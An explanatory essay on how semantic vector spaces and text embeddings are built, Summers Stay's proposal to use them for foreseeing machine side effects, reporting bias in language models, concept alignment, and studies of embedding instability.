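# Unreliability, Opacity and Inherited Bias in Learned Semantic Vector Spaces

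## How text is turned into vectors, and how the vectors are compared

A semantic vector space represents meanings as points. A computer program reads a large body of text (a corpus) and gives each word, sentence or document a list of numbers, chosen so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a vector, which language researchers call an embedding. Just as two numbers mark a point on a map and three mark a point in a room, 300 numbers mark a point in a 300-dimensional space. A program can then compare words by the distance and direction between their points.

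In the 1950s the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth noticed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, an observation now called the distributional hypothesis. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who reads that ongchoi is good sautéed with garlic or over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will guess that it is a leafy green (it is water spinach). The idea of representing words as points in space came from psychology, where in 1957 Osgood and colleagues used people's ratings to place words along three scales, for pleasantness, intensity and control.

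Rating every word by hand is slow, and the distributional hypothesis offers a way to get the numbers from text alone. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, points out that this applies the hypothesis in reverse. Harris claimed that similar meanings produce similar contexts, while the method infers similar meanings from similar contexts. This inference can be wrong, because topic, style and habit also affect which words appear together.

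### Counting contexts

The simplest vectors are rows of a table. Each row stands for a word, each column for a possible context word, and each cell holds the number of times the column word appears within, say, four words of the row word. Real tables have 10,000 to 50,000 columns, mostly filled with zeros. An invented miniature with three columns is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | road | sea | safety |
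|---|---|---|---|
| seat belt | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| life jacket | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| car | 5 | 0 | 0 |

One way to compare two rows is the dot product, which multiplies them column by column and adds up the results:

$$v \cdot w = \sum_i v_i w_i$$

Seat belt and car score 8 × 5 = 40, while seat belt and life jacket score 6 × 6 = 36. The trouble is that the dot product grows with the size of the counts, so a frequent word scores high against almost everything. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by the length of each vector:

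$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}, \qquad |v| = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors of raw counts can't have a cosine below 0, because counts are never negative. In the miniature, seat belt and life jacket both have length 10 and car has length 5, so the cosine is 40/50 = 0.80 for seat belt and car, and 36/100 = 0.36 for seat belt and life jacket.

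Seat belts are related to cars by topic, since both involve roads, and to life jackets by function, since both keep people alive in an accident. The similarity score combines both kinds of likeness in one number, so you can't tell from a score of 0.80 which kind produced it. Someone searching for the boat equivalent of a seat belt would get "car" before "life jacket".

Whether a word's vector is closest to those of similar things or to those of words on the same topic depends partly on the width of the window in which the program counts nearby words. Jurafsky and Martin report a test with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, the most similar words were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood", which belong to the same story but aren't schools.

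### Weighting and compressing the table

Raw counts also give too much credit to contexts that are common everywhere. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

The textbook's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* calculates PMI from Wikipedia counts, assuming for simplicity that only four words and five contexts exist. "Data" appears near "information" 3,982 times and "sugar" appears near "strawberry" only 19 times, but the first pair has a PMI of 0.09 and the second 5.51. The first pair scores low because both words are so common in these counts that they would appear together almost as often by chance.

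Most practitioners replace negative pointwise mutual information (PMI) values with zero, because it takes an enormous amount of text to show that two words occur together less often than chance predicts. If each makes up one word in a million, chance predicts a joint probability of one in a million million, and few corpora are large enough to show that the true figure is lower. PMI also tends to be very high for very rare words, so people adjust the formula to reduce this effect.

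Applying the same correction to the seat-belt table raises the score for "seat belt" and "car" from 0.80 to 0.91 and lowers the score for "seat belt" and "life jacket" from 0.36 to 0.08. "Safety" appears near "seat belt" six times, but about five appearances would be expected by chance, so the correction gives them little weight. The table's nine cells are invented, so they support only limited conclusions. Still, the underlying counts haven't changed, and a routine processing choice has nearly erased the similarity that came from the shared function of seat belts and life jackets.

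The weighted table is still very wide, and it treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) deals with both problems. It writes the table $M$ as a product of three matrices and keeps only the $d$ strongest components:

$$M \approx U_d\, \Sigma_d\, V_d^{\top}$$

Each component combines the original columns, and SVD orders the components by how much of the table's variation they account for. Columns that rise and fall together, as "car" and "automobile" would, largely merge into the same components. Latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester and colleagues introduced around 1990, applied this to a table of words against documents and kept the first 300 components. Unlike the first column of the miniature, which means "road", the first dimension after SVD has no simple label, because it combines positive and negative weights on thousands of contexts.

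### Word2vec and GloVe

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, reaches short vectors without ever building the table. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, trains a small classifier on the question of whether a given word is likely to occur near another. Every word gets two vectors, $w$ for its role as the target and $c$ for its role as a context, and all of them start out as random numbers. The classifier's estimate that a pair is genuine is

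$$P(+\mid w,c) = \sigma(c \cdot w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\cdot w}}$$

The program then goes through the corpus. When it finds "jam" near "apricot", it treats the two as a real pair and draws $k$ random words, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", as noise. It adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

$$L = -\Big[\log \sigma(c_{\text{pos}} \cdot w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-c_{\text{neg}_i} \cdot w)\Big]$$

In effect, each training step moves the vector for "apricot" towards the vector for "jam" and away from those for "Tolstoy" and "matrix", by an amount proportional to the classifier's error. The purpose of training is to produce these vectors, so the classifier's answers are no longer needed once training ends.

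This looks quite unlike counting, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that it comes to nearly the same thing. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose a pair turns up $a$ times as real text and $b$ times as noise. The loss for that pair is smallest when the classifier's estimate equals $a/(a+b)$, which happens when $c \cdot w = \log(a/b)$. Real pairs turn up in proportion to $P(w,c)$, and noise pairs in proportion to $k\,P(w)\,P(c)$. So the best value is

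$$c \cdot w = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

That is PMI again (up to the base of the logarithm), shifted by a constant. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the proof assumes vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real word2vec vectors have a few hundred, so they can only approximate the table, much as SVD does. Standard word2vec also draws rare noise words somewhat more often than their frequency warrants, which changes the formula slightly.

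GloVe, released by Pennington and colleagues in 2014, goes back to the counts openly. As *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes it, GloVe is implicitly a factorisation of the table of log-counts, usually with an extra number $b$ for each word to absorb its overall frequency:

$$w_i \cdot c_j + b_i + b_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the number of times words $i$ and $j$ occur together. Subtracting this equation for one word from the same equation for another gives a hint of why differences between vectors might carry meaning. Apart from the frequency terms, the difference between two word vectors records how many times more often the first word than the second keeps company with each context.

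Researchers call such a difference a direction and take it to stand for a concept. In the miniature, life jacket minus seat belt is (−8, 8, 0). The safety values cancel, leaving a direction from road to sea. Adding it to car gives (−3, 8, 0), which would have a cosine of 0.94 with a row for "ship" at (0, 5, 0). The best-known example in real vectors is that king − man + woman is close to queen. Researchers are still studying why trained vectors form these analogies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes the theoretical origin as unclear, then proposes a model.

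The more everyday way to look into a space is to list a word's nearest neighbours, the items whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with it. In one GloVe space the seven nearest to "frog" are "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus", four of them scientific names for frogs. Near neighbours tell a reader more than distant ones do. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, a 2021 note on the pitfalls of the geometry, explains that two points picked at random in 1,000 dimensions almost always sit close to 90 degrees apart, so even an angle of 70 degrees is notable. It also warns that closeness doesn't carry over from pair to pair. "Glass" can be near "gin" and near "silicate" while "gin" and "silicate" have nothing to do with each other. (Trained vectors don't scatter at random, which is one of the known faults of cosine similarity.)

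### Hidden states and text-embedding models

SVD, word2vec and GloVe produce static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, so "mouse" has one vector for both the animal and the computer device. Language models compute vectors that depend on context. A language model starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), in a layer that Boleda likens to the model's lexicon. It then passes these vectors through a stack of further layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the tokens around it, or in most chatbots only from those before it. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. The hidden states for "mouse" differ between "the cat chased the mouse" and "she plugged in the mouse", even though the starting vector is the same.

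Co-occurrence still matters in language models. To predict the next word, a model typically takes the dot product of its last hidden state with a vector for each candidate, so contexts with similar likely continuations tend to get similar hidden states. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues from a mathematical analysis that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics, similar to the components SVD extracts from a table of counts. The analysis uses a simplified model of training, so it suggests what large networks may do but doesn't prove it.

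For search and sorting, people usually want one vector for a whole passage. A text-embedding model gets it by boiling down the hidden states of a language model, often by averaging them or taking the last one. Hidden states trained only to predict words tend to make poor measures of likeness, so developers train the model further by contrastive learning. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, for instance a question and a passage that answers it, or two phrasings of one sentence. For a text $q$ with its partner $d^{+}$, among a batch of texts $d_1, \dots, d_N$ that includes the partner, a common loss is

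$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,d^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(q,\,d_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The loss falls when $q$ moves closer to its partner or further from the other texts. It's the same pull and push as in word2vec, with whole passages in place of words.

The developers' choice of training pairs determines much of what "similar" means in a text-embedding model. In the miniature, "seat belt" scores 0.80 with "car" and 0.36 with "life jacket". If the training data pair "seat belt" with "car" and use "life jacket" as the other text, the loss with $\tau$ at 0.1 is about 0.01, and training barely changes the vectors. If the data pair "seat belt" with "life jacket" instead, the loss is about 4.4, and training pushes the vectors strongly toward the reverse order. A general-purpose model learns from many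 kinds of pairs at once, so there's no reason to expect its single score to separate topic from function.

### Present uses and the three complaints

The main use of text embeddings today is document search, including search on behalf of language models. In that case, a system embeds the user's question, fetches the passages with the nearest embeddings and gives them to the model to use in its answer. People also use embeddings to sort and filter text in bulk. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, used an existing embedding model to cluster about 6.8 million texts, and later removed near-duplicate questions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Testers of language models cluster failures in the same way to find recurring mistakes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, observe that embeddings of the prompts alone tend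 to group failures by subject and lump together different kinds of error, so they embed each prompt with a written description of the mistake.

*Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) brings together three complaints that critics make about learned semantic vector spaces. The spaces are unreliable because their outputs vary in ways the input doesn't explain. They are poorly understood because nobody can fully say what their geometry encodes. They are also biased by their source text, since they inherit its associations and its gaps.

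## A proposal to foresee side effects with word vectors

Summers Stay, a researcher at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, listed these faults while recommending the method. He hoped semantic vector spaces could help a machine detect when an action it was about to take might cause an accident.

Summers Stay begins with how engineers make ordinary machinery safe. They go through a design part by part, estimate how likely each part is to fail and add backups where a failure could injure someone. That's manageable for a supermarket conveyor belt, which has two states and one sensor that switches between them. An autonomous machine chooses among many actions, meets varied situations and changes as it learns, so nobody can analyse every case beforehand. Summers Stay concludes that the machine has to analyse the safety of its own actions as it operates.

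To foresee side effects, a machine needs to know about much more than its own task, including what people want from the task but don't say. In one of the chapter's examples, a boy hits a baseball through a window and his mother tells him not to do that again. She could mean that he should never swing a bat, or even never move his arms. The boy works out that he also shouldn't throw a stick near a lamp, because it could break something fragile in the same way. Summers Stay thought a machine would need this ability to extend an instruction by analogy. He didn't think a blanket rule against side effects could replace it, since people welcome some side effects and the machine would have to know which.

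### Knowledge bases and their gaps

The older way to give a computer common sense is to combine a knowledge base, a database of facts entered by hand, with a program that draws deductions from them. Summers Stay complains that a small mismatch in wording can make this approach fail. Suppose the knowledge base contains the fact that gasoline causes a fire hazard. Someone who asks what gasoline has a tendency to do gets no answer unless somebody has also entered rules connecting "causes" with "has a tendency to" and "fire hazard" with "burn rapidly".

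Many facts are also missing altogether. Summers-Stay, Voss and Cassidy (2016), in *Using a Distributional Semantic Vector Space with a Knowledge Base for Reasoning*, looked up 1,600 common American first names in ResearchCyc, a large knowledge base of common-sense facts. It had gender information for only 146 of them. (Summers-Stay is the same person; the chapter prints his name without the hyphen.)

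Their system, Displacer, fills such gaps from word2vec. Given a term that the knowledge base doesn't cover, Displacer finds terms with nearby vectors, looks up the answers for those, and shifts each answer by the difference between the two terms' vectors. If the knowledge base lacked the capital of France but had Madrid for Spain, Displacer could take the vector for Madrid, subtract Spain, add France and look for the nearest word. It makes this guess only after the knowledge base has finished its deductions. Summers-Stay and colleagues regard any fact that comes only from a vector space as inherently uncertain, and an early guess would feed into every later step.

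### Chaining facts by adding vectors

In the chapter, Summers Stay more boldly proposes doing the deductions inside the vector space as well. He starts with a space built by hand from simple parts, in which snow is precipitation + frozen and icy roads is frozen + road. The step from snow to icy roads is then the vector road − precipitation, and adding the same vector to rain gives wet roads.

The hazard example works in a similar way. A finger is on a cutting board, and people use a knife on a cutting board, so the knife could affect the finger. Writing each link as a difference between two vectors and adding them gives

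$$(\text{board} - \text{finger}) + (\text{knife} - \text{board}) = \text{knife} - \text{finger}$$

A knowledge base would have to search through a tree of possible links to connect the finger to the knife, whereas word vectors need only a single addition. Summers Stay uses this example to illustrate how the reasoning would work, and doesn't report running it on real word vectors.

The cutting board cancels out of the sum, as would anything else in its place. If the finger were inside a cut-resistant glove, (glove − finger) + (knife − glove) would also equal knife − finger, so the arithmetic gives the same vector for a danger and for the protection against it. To tell them apart, the chapter relies on a rule: if X is located at Y, and people use Z with Y, then Z could affect X. Somebody has to write that rule, much as they would for a knowledge base. A person or sensor also has to report that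 the finger is on the board right now, since this can't be learned from newspaper text.

Summers-Stay (2017), in *Deductive and Analogical Reasoning on a Semantically Embedded Knowledge Graph*, tried chaining on real data. He represented each fact linking a term $a$ to a term $b$ by the vector $f = b - a$. To connect a starting term $g$ to a target $p$, a program looks for a few facts whose vectors add up to the difference between them:

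$$p - g \approx \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Nearly all the weights $w_i$ are zero, and the facts with non-zero weights are the candidates for the chain.

This method is attractive because the links between facts don't have to match exactly. Suppose the knowledge base says that Michael Jackson is a songwriter and that a musician composes music. These facts don't strictly connect, but "songwriter" and "musician" have similar vectors, so the program can still link Michael Jackson to music. However, the calculation doesn't account for the kind of relation in each fact, so the glove problem fully applies unless someone restricts which relations can be used.

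Summers-Stay tested the program on pairs of terms that he knew to be connected, using 906,000 facts. It always found a chain when one step was enough, but only 65 percent of the time for two steps, 37 percent for three, and between 22 and 35 percent for four to seven. One likely reason is that different facts can have identical sums. Finger to board plus rain to road gives the same total as finger to road plus rain to board, so the total doesn't determine which facts went into it. Every pair in the test had a real connection, so the test couldn't measure the rate of false alarms, which would matter a great deal to a machine that checked all its own actions.

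### Analogies that worked and analogies that didn't

The chapter's other tool is analogy. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", a program computes

$$D = B + C - A$$

and looks for the nearest word. Summers Stay works through "bear is to hiker as shark is to what". Treat a bear as woods + predator, a hiker as woods + tourist and a shark as sea + predator. The sum comes to sea + tourist, which is close to a snorkeler. With vectors learned from text, nobody has to supply these parts by hand, and Summers Stay expected seat belt, car and life preserver to lead to a ship or boat in the same way.

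Summers Stay also had a program average the vectors of rhyming or alliterative word pairs and pick the pair nearest to a given term. The program chose "head bed" for pillow, "knitter sitter" for rocking chair and "anthropomorphic automaton" for robot. These are pretty good, and he takes them as evidence that the vectors capture some aspects of meaning. But he prints results for only 18 terms and gives no success rate, so it's hard to know how typical these examples are.

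Summers Stay notes that the nearest neighbours of "safe" include "secure", "reliable" and "protected", but also "unsafe", "dangerous" and "hazardous", because opposites occur in similar contexts. A machine that judged actions by their closeness to "safe" could therefore give a dangerous action a good score. He suggests building a separate vector for the concept by adding up the vectors of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and giving negative weights to the opposites, but he expects the new vector to remain very close to the old one.

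Word2vec also failed on an analogy about colour. People easily see that blueberry is to blue jay as strawberry is to cardinal, since cardinals are red. Word2vec returned blue jays, grackle, indigo bunting, chickadee, robin and several other birds, along with a raccoon. Summers Stay saw no tendency for the birds to be red. Newspapers rarely mention the colour of strawberries, cardinals or fire engines, and have no reason to discuss the three in the same way. He adds that books for toddlers might have given a different result.

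There is also a limit that more text can't remove. Suppose a single vector $r$ stood for the relation between a store and the products it carries. Walmart sells both peanut butter and jelly, so

$$\text{Walmart} + r = \text{peanut butter} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Walmart} + r = \text{jelly}$$

which can only hold if peanut butter and jelly have the same vector. If Costco sells peanut butter too, Walmart and Costco must also have the same vector. With real vectors the equations only need to hold roughly, but the approximation gets worse as the products become more varied. Summers Stay accepts that displacement vectors really suit only one-to-one relations, such as a cow and its moo, and suggests that a neural network could learn the others. This seems like a bigger problem for his purpose than he makes of it, since hazards are mostly not one-to-one. A knife can cut many things, and many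 things can cut a finger.

Trying to repair the space by adding facts that people have checked can damage other parts of it. Summers Stay cites work by Faruqui and colleagues, who moved word vectors to fit known relations better. The vectors became worse at analogies involving other relations unless the researchers took care to preserve the existing structure. For example, moving "strawberry" closer to "cardinal" because both are red also changes the difference between "strawberry" and "jam", which could disrupt any analogy that depends on that difference.

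### Reporting bias

The missing red birds are an example of reporting bias, the tendency of people not to state the obvious. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured this bias for colour. They asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours, then counted how often colour words come directly before the objects' names in Google's collection of books.

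"Green banana" appeared more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers generally mentioned colour least when it was most predictable. On average, a colour word came before 5.6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20.3 percent for objects that come in any colour, such as cars and shirts.

Paik and colleagues then tested language models trained only on text, and found that their answers matched the colours in the text more closely than the colours people reported. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models. The table gives the share of one-colour objects for which each method picked the right colour.

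| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most frequent colour word in Google Books | 43.9% |
| GPT-2 | 40.4% |
| RoBERTa | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version | 80.8% |

The GPT-3 and PaLM figures come from prompts that included five worked examples. Without examples, the largest versions scored 71.2 and 53.0 percent, so the models contained some of the knowledge but didn't reliably produce it. The largest PaLM's remaining errors were mostly debatable. Liu and colleagues analysed ten of them and considered only one (red picnic baskets) a clear mistake.

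It's less clear why size helped. The counts from books cover only colour words directly before the object, and Liu and colleagues note that longer passages may state the typical colour. A large model could have memorised such passages. Whether or not it did, it learned the colours from text, so the text must have contained that information. Summers Stay was right that text underreports colour, but a better learner could recover much of what word2vec missed.

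Those models date from 2022 or earlier, and colour is an easy case. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that the bias persists in models that learn from images and captions. Someone who captions a picture of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will then fall, because every reader knows it. A machine would need that kind of fact to foresee an accident. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.2 percent of captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, actually express what comes before or after something.

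They tested models on time order, spatial relations, counting and negation, all of which captions tend to leave out. Open-source models scored on average 54 points below people, and neither larger models nor more training data produced the missing skills. Asking caption writers for the information they would normally omit did help. These models work with images, so the results don't transfer directly to models trained on text alone, but they do make it hard to assume that reporting bias goes away with scale.

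### Shared concepts and alien concepts

Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, was concerned that an AI might divide up the world in ways people wouldn't recognise. This mismatch is deeper than a missing fact, since a machine that had never heard that strawberries are red could still have a concept of a strawberry much like ours. An instruction such as "stay in this box" is only useful if the AI and the person giving the instruction have similar ideas of what being in the box means.

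Sotala hypothesised that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that both brains and machines would tend to find it. He saw the regular geometry of word vectors as mildly encouraging evidence. He also proposed enforcing similarity between the two by first training a classifier to recognise concepts from human brain activity, then training the AI so that the same classifier could pick out those concepts in its internal representations.

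In a related paper, whose abstract the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, Kaj Sotala argued that the human brain may form concepts by a fairly limited set of rules, which an AI could copy. This would be useful for concepts like well-being or rights, which have no exact definition a programmer could write down. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists a recommended grant of $20,000 for a project to study the idea, partly through experiments.

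One reader supported the hypothesis, replying that it follows from there being a single optimal solution to any learning problem. Sotala was more cautious, because this argument requires the same organisation to be best for brain cells and for digital computers, which he thought was probably not literally true. It also requires the human brain to be close to the optimum. He considered that plausible for combining sight and touch, but not for abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have had much effect on how the brain does it.

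Later evidence partly supports Sotala. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models infer concepts from their definitions, and found that the resulting representations predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity well. But these models learn from human writing, so one would expect some agreement. Sotala had already raised this objection to his own use of word vectors, noting that a system that learned about the world by itself might form quite different concepts.

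Even an AI that started out with human concepts might acquire new ones. Sotala compared this to the invention of the aeroplane, which made it matter whether landowners' rights extended upwards. The old idea of a boundary didn't settle the question, so people had to go back to what they wanted from property rights. A high-flying plane does the owner no harm, and asking every owner below for permission would make flying impractical. Sotala hoped that an AI could revise its concepts in a similar way, by checking which revision best served its existing values. But someone must first specify those values correctly, which is the hard part. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, an exploratory paper in the philosophy of language, accepts that the contents of an AI's thoughts could be alien to us, but concludes that we could still find ways to communicate with it.

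### Asking a language model instead

Today a developer who wanted a machine to check its plans for side effects would probably describe each plan to a language model and ask what could go wrong, which is much easier than chaining word2vec vectors together. The model can take account of the glove as well as the knife, and nobody has to phrase the question to suit a database. But it may still overlook something too obvious to mention.

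*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models for a failure of this kind. The title refers to a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. Several models recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 such questions, each describing a task that can't work and adding numbers that invite a calculation. In one question the user wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, and in another the user wants to light a lighter 50 metres under water.

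The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to plan around it in 54.8 percent of cases. Eight of the 12 models did so in fewer than 30 percent. These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the questions and selected versions that had already caused a strong model to fail. But they show that recent models from more than one company have this weakness.

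The models often had the relevant knowledge. When a model had gone along with an impossible task, it could often answer correctly once Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact on its own. Some models mentioned the obstacle without being asked. GLM-5.1 did so and then helped with the plan anyway in 44.0 percent of all cases, more often than it avoided the trap (27.1 percent). This fault differs from the one behind the blue jay analogy, where word2vec had little information about colour. It may also be easier to fix, since changing only the prompt removed much of the problem.

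SaliTrap tests written answers, and its questions are about plans that can't succeed rather than plans that would injure someone. A kitchen robot would also have to notice where the fingers are and stop the knife in time. Summers Stay didn't expect a machine to learn that from text. He thought it would have to learn most physical consequences from experience, by trying out actions in a safe play environment.

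## Neighbours and scores that change from one training run or model to the next

Most of the methods that Summers Stay proposed end with a program computing a point in the space and looking up the nearest word. The word it finds depends partly on which version of the space it uses. Training word2vec twice on the same text with the same settings produces two spaces in which many words have partly different neighbours.

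Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, defined the stability of a word as the share of its nearest neighbours on which two spaces agree. For a word $w$ and two spaces $A$ and $B$, they took the ten nearest neighbours of $w$ in each space and counted the overlap:

$$\text{stability}(w) = \frac{|N_A(w) \cap N_B(w)|}{10}$$

With more than two spaces, they averaged the overlap over all pairs. One of their examples is "international" in three word2vec spaces trained on arts articles from the *New York Times*, each with different random starting values. The first and second spaces shared four of the word's ten nearest neighbours, the first and third shared three, and the second and third shared five. The average is four out of ten, or a stability of 40 percent. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists,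 while "Egyptian" appeared in two and "jazz" in one.

Some researchers use the Jaccard coefficient instead, which divides the overlap by the number of distinct words in the two lists. Two lists of ten that share four words contain 16 distinct words, so the same agreement comes out as 25 percent. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

Low stability doesn't necessarily mean the neighbours are bad. If 30 words are almost equally close to "international", a tiny change in the angles between vectors can change which of them make the top ten. The cut-off at ten is also somewhat arbitrary. When Wendlandt and colleagues varied it, the results for GloVe stayed about the same, but those for word2vec changed a good deal, especially for rare words.

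### Why some words are more stable than others

To find out what makes a word stable, Wendlandt and colleagues studied the 2,521 words that occur in all seven of their text collections: five sections of the *New York Times*, the five combined, and the English proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained vectors on each collection with word2vec, GloVe and a PMI table reduced by SVD, in five sizes from 50 to 800 dimensions. They fitted a linear model to predict a word's stability between two of these spaces from properties of the word, the texts and the algorithms.

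The model's $R^2$ was 0.301, so it accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in stability. That's not much, given that many comparisons were between spaces trained on different texts or by different algorithms, where one would expect these factors to matter a lot.

Words were more stable when both spaces came from the same kind of text. In those comparisons, GloVe was the most stable algorithm, with the PMI table close behind and word2vec well below. Numerals had an average stability of 47 percent, nouns 30 percent and punctuation marks 22 percent. Raw frequency alone explained almost none of the variation in stability ($R^2$ = 0.008), even though a program has less evidence about a rare word. In a separate test on a smaller corpus, rare words tended to be unstable and common words stable, but the stability of words in between varied enormously.

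The largest weights in the model were for the position at which a word first appears in the training text, and Wendlandt and colleagues concluded that the order of the text is important. This is hard to judge from the weights, because a weight depends on the range of the feature as well as its influence. Removing the position features lowered $R^2$ only from 0.301 to 0.291. Common words also tend to appear early in a text, so position may partly reflect frequency.

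### Random choices and missing documents

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested the effect of text order along with several other sources of variation. Some of the variation comes from the algorithms. Word2vec chooses its starting vectors and noise words at random, and the order of the text can affect its results. GloVe also starts from random values, but it trains on co-occurrence counts collected beforehand, so text order doesn't affect it. Latent semantic analysis can vary because fast SVD programs use random approximations, and a PMI table can vary if the program randomly skips some occurrences of very frequent words.

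The choice of documents is another source of variation. Antoniak and Mimno were interested in researchers who use word vectors to study a group of writers and can't simply collect more text. In their opening example, the words nearest to "marijuana" include "testing", "addiction" and "steroid" in the *New York Times* sports pages, "tobacco" and "caffeine" on a Reddit science forum, and "heroin" and "crack" in the opinions of a US federal appeals court. These lists might change if a few of the documents were different, so they aren't enough to conclude that the court sees marijuana as a hard drug and the Reddit users don't.

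They trained models in three settings. In the first, the corpus stayed the same, so any variation came from the algorithm. In the second, they shuffled the documents. In the third, they drew a bootstrap sample, picking documents at random from the corpus, with repeats allowed, until the sample was as large as the original. A corpus of documents A, B and C might become B, A, A. They trained 50 models for each combination of setting, algorithm and corpus, which made 3,600 models across four algorithms and six corpora.

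Shuffling the documents added little to the variation already present between identical runs. This is better evidence about order than the regression weights, because Antoniak and Mimno changed only the order. Resampling the documents added much more variation, though less for the PMI table than for the other methods. In one sample of opinions from another federal appeals court, the words nearest to "abortion" concerned dates, viability and surgery. In a second sample, they concerned jails, visits and pain, and in a third, family members and parts of the body. Someone who had trained only one model could have found a plausible explanation for any of these lists.

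Antoniak and Mimno describe the vectors as highly sensitive to small changes in the corpus. A bootstrap sample isn't a very small change, however. The chance that a given document is missing from it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

so each sample leaves out more than a third of the documents and repeats others. It's still a fair test if the corpus is meant to represent a wider body of writing, because then the documents in it are themselves only a sample. The corpora were also small by the standards of word vectors. The one in the "abortion" example has about 20 million words. Variation increased further when Antoniak and Mimno used only a fifth of a corpus, so one would expect it to shrink with more text.

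### Predictions that change with the vectors

In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) still found instability with much more text. They measured it by training a classifier on each of two sets of vectors and counting how often the two classifiers disagreed, rather than by comparing neighbours. On a yes-or-no question, one classifier must be wrong whenever they disagree, but their overall accuracy can still be identical. A developer who looks only at accuracy may therefore not notice that many individual decisions have changed.

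In their introduction, Leszczynski and colleagues report that adding 1 percent more text to the vectors' training data can change 15 percent of a classifier's predictions about whether a sentence is positive or negative. They don't specify there which vectors produced this figure. Their main experiments compare vectors trained on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, each with about 4.5 billion words and punctuation marks. The table shows how often the classifiers disagreed on one sentiment test when the vectors had 400 dimensions and were stored at full precision. It also shows how often they disagreed when they used the same vectors but were trained differently.

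| What changed | word2vec | Factorised PMI table |
|---|---|---|
| Text behind the vectors | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Order of the classifier's training examples | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Classifier's random starting values | 3.5% | 7.1% |

With these large vectors, a year of edits to Wikipedia had about the same effect as shuffling the classifier's training examples, so the 15 percent is possible but not typical. Some of the effect of the new text may also be ordinary variation between runs. Leszczynski and colleagues used the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for both copies, but once the text differs, the same random numbers no longer go with the same words.

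Disagreement was higher when the vectors took up less memory. Developers can save memory by using fewer dimensions or by rounding each number so that it needs fewer bits. For vectors of up to about 1,000 bits per word, the average relationship was

$$\text{disagreement in percent} \approx C - 1.3\,\log_2 M$$

where $M$ is the number of bits per word and $C$ depends on the task. Every doubling of memory lowers disagreement by about 1.3 percentage points. Going from 25 bits to 800 takes five doublings and saves about 6.5 points. Beyond 1,000 bits there was little further gain, and a vector of 100 dimensions at the usual 32 bits already has 3,200. The rule matters mainly to developers who compress their vectors heavily.

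These experiments also support using neighbour overlap as a measure. Across five tasks and three algorithms, pairs of spaces with less overlap generally had classifiers that disagreed more, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.94. A developer with two versions of the vectors can therefore compare neighbours, with little computation, for a warning of how much the predictions will change.

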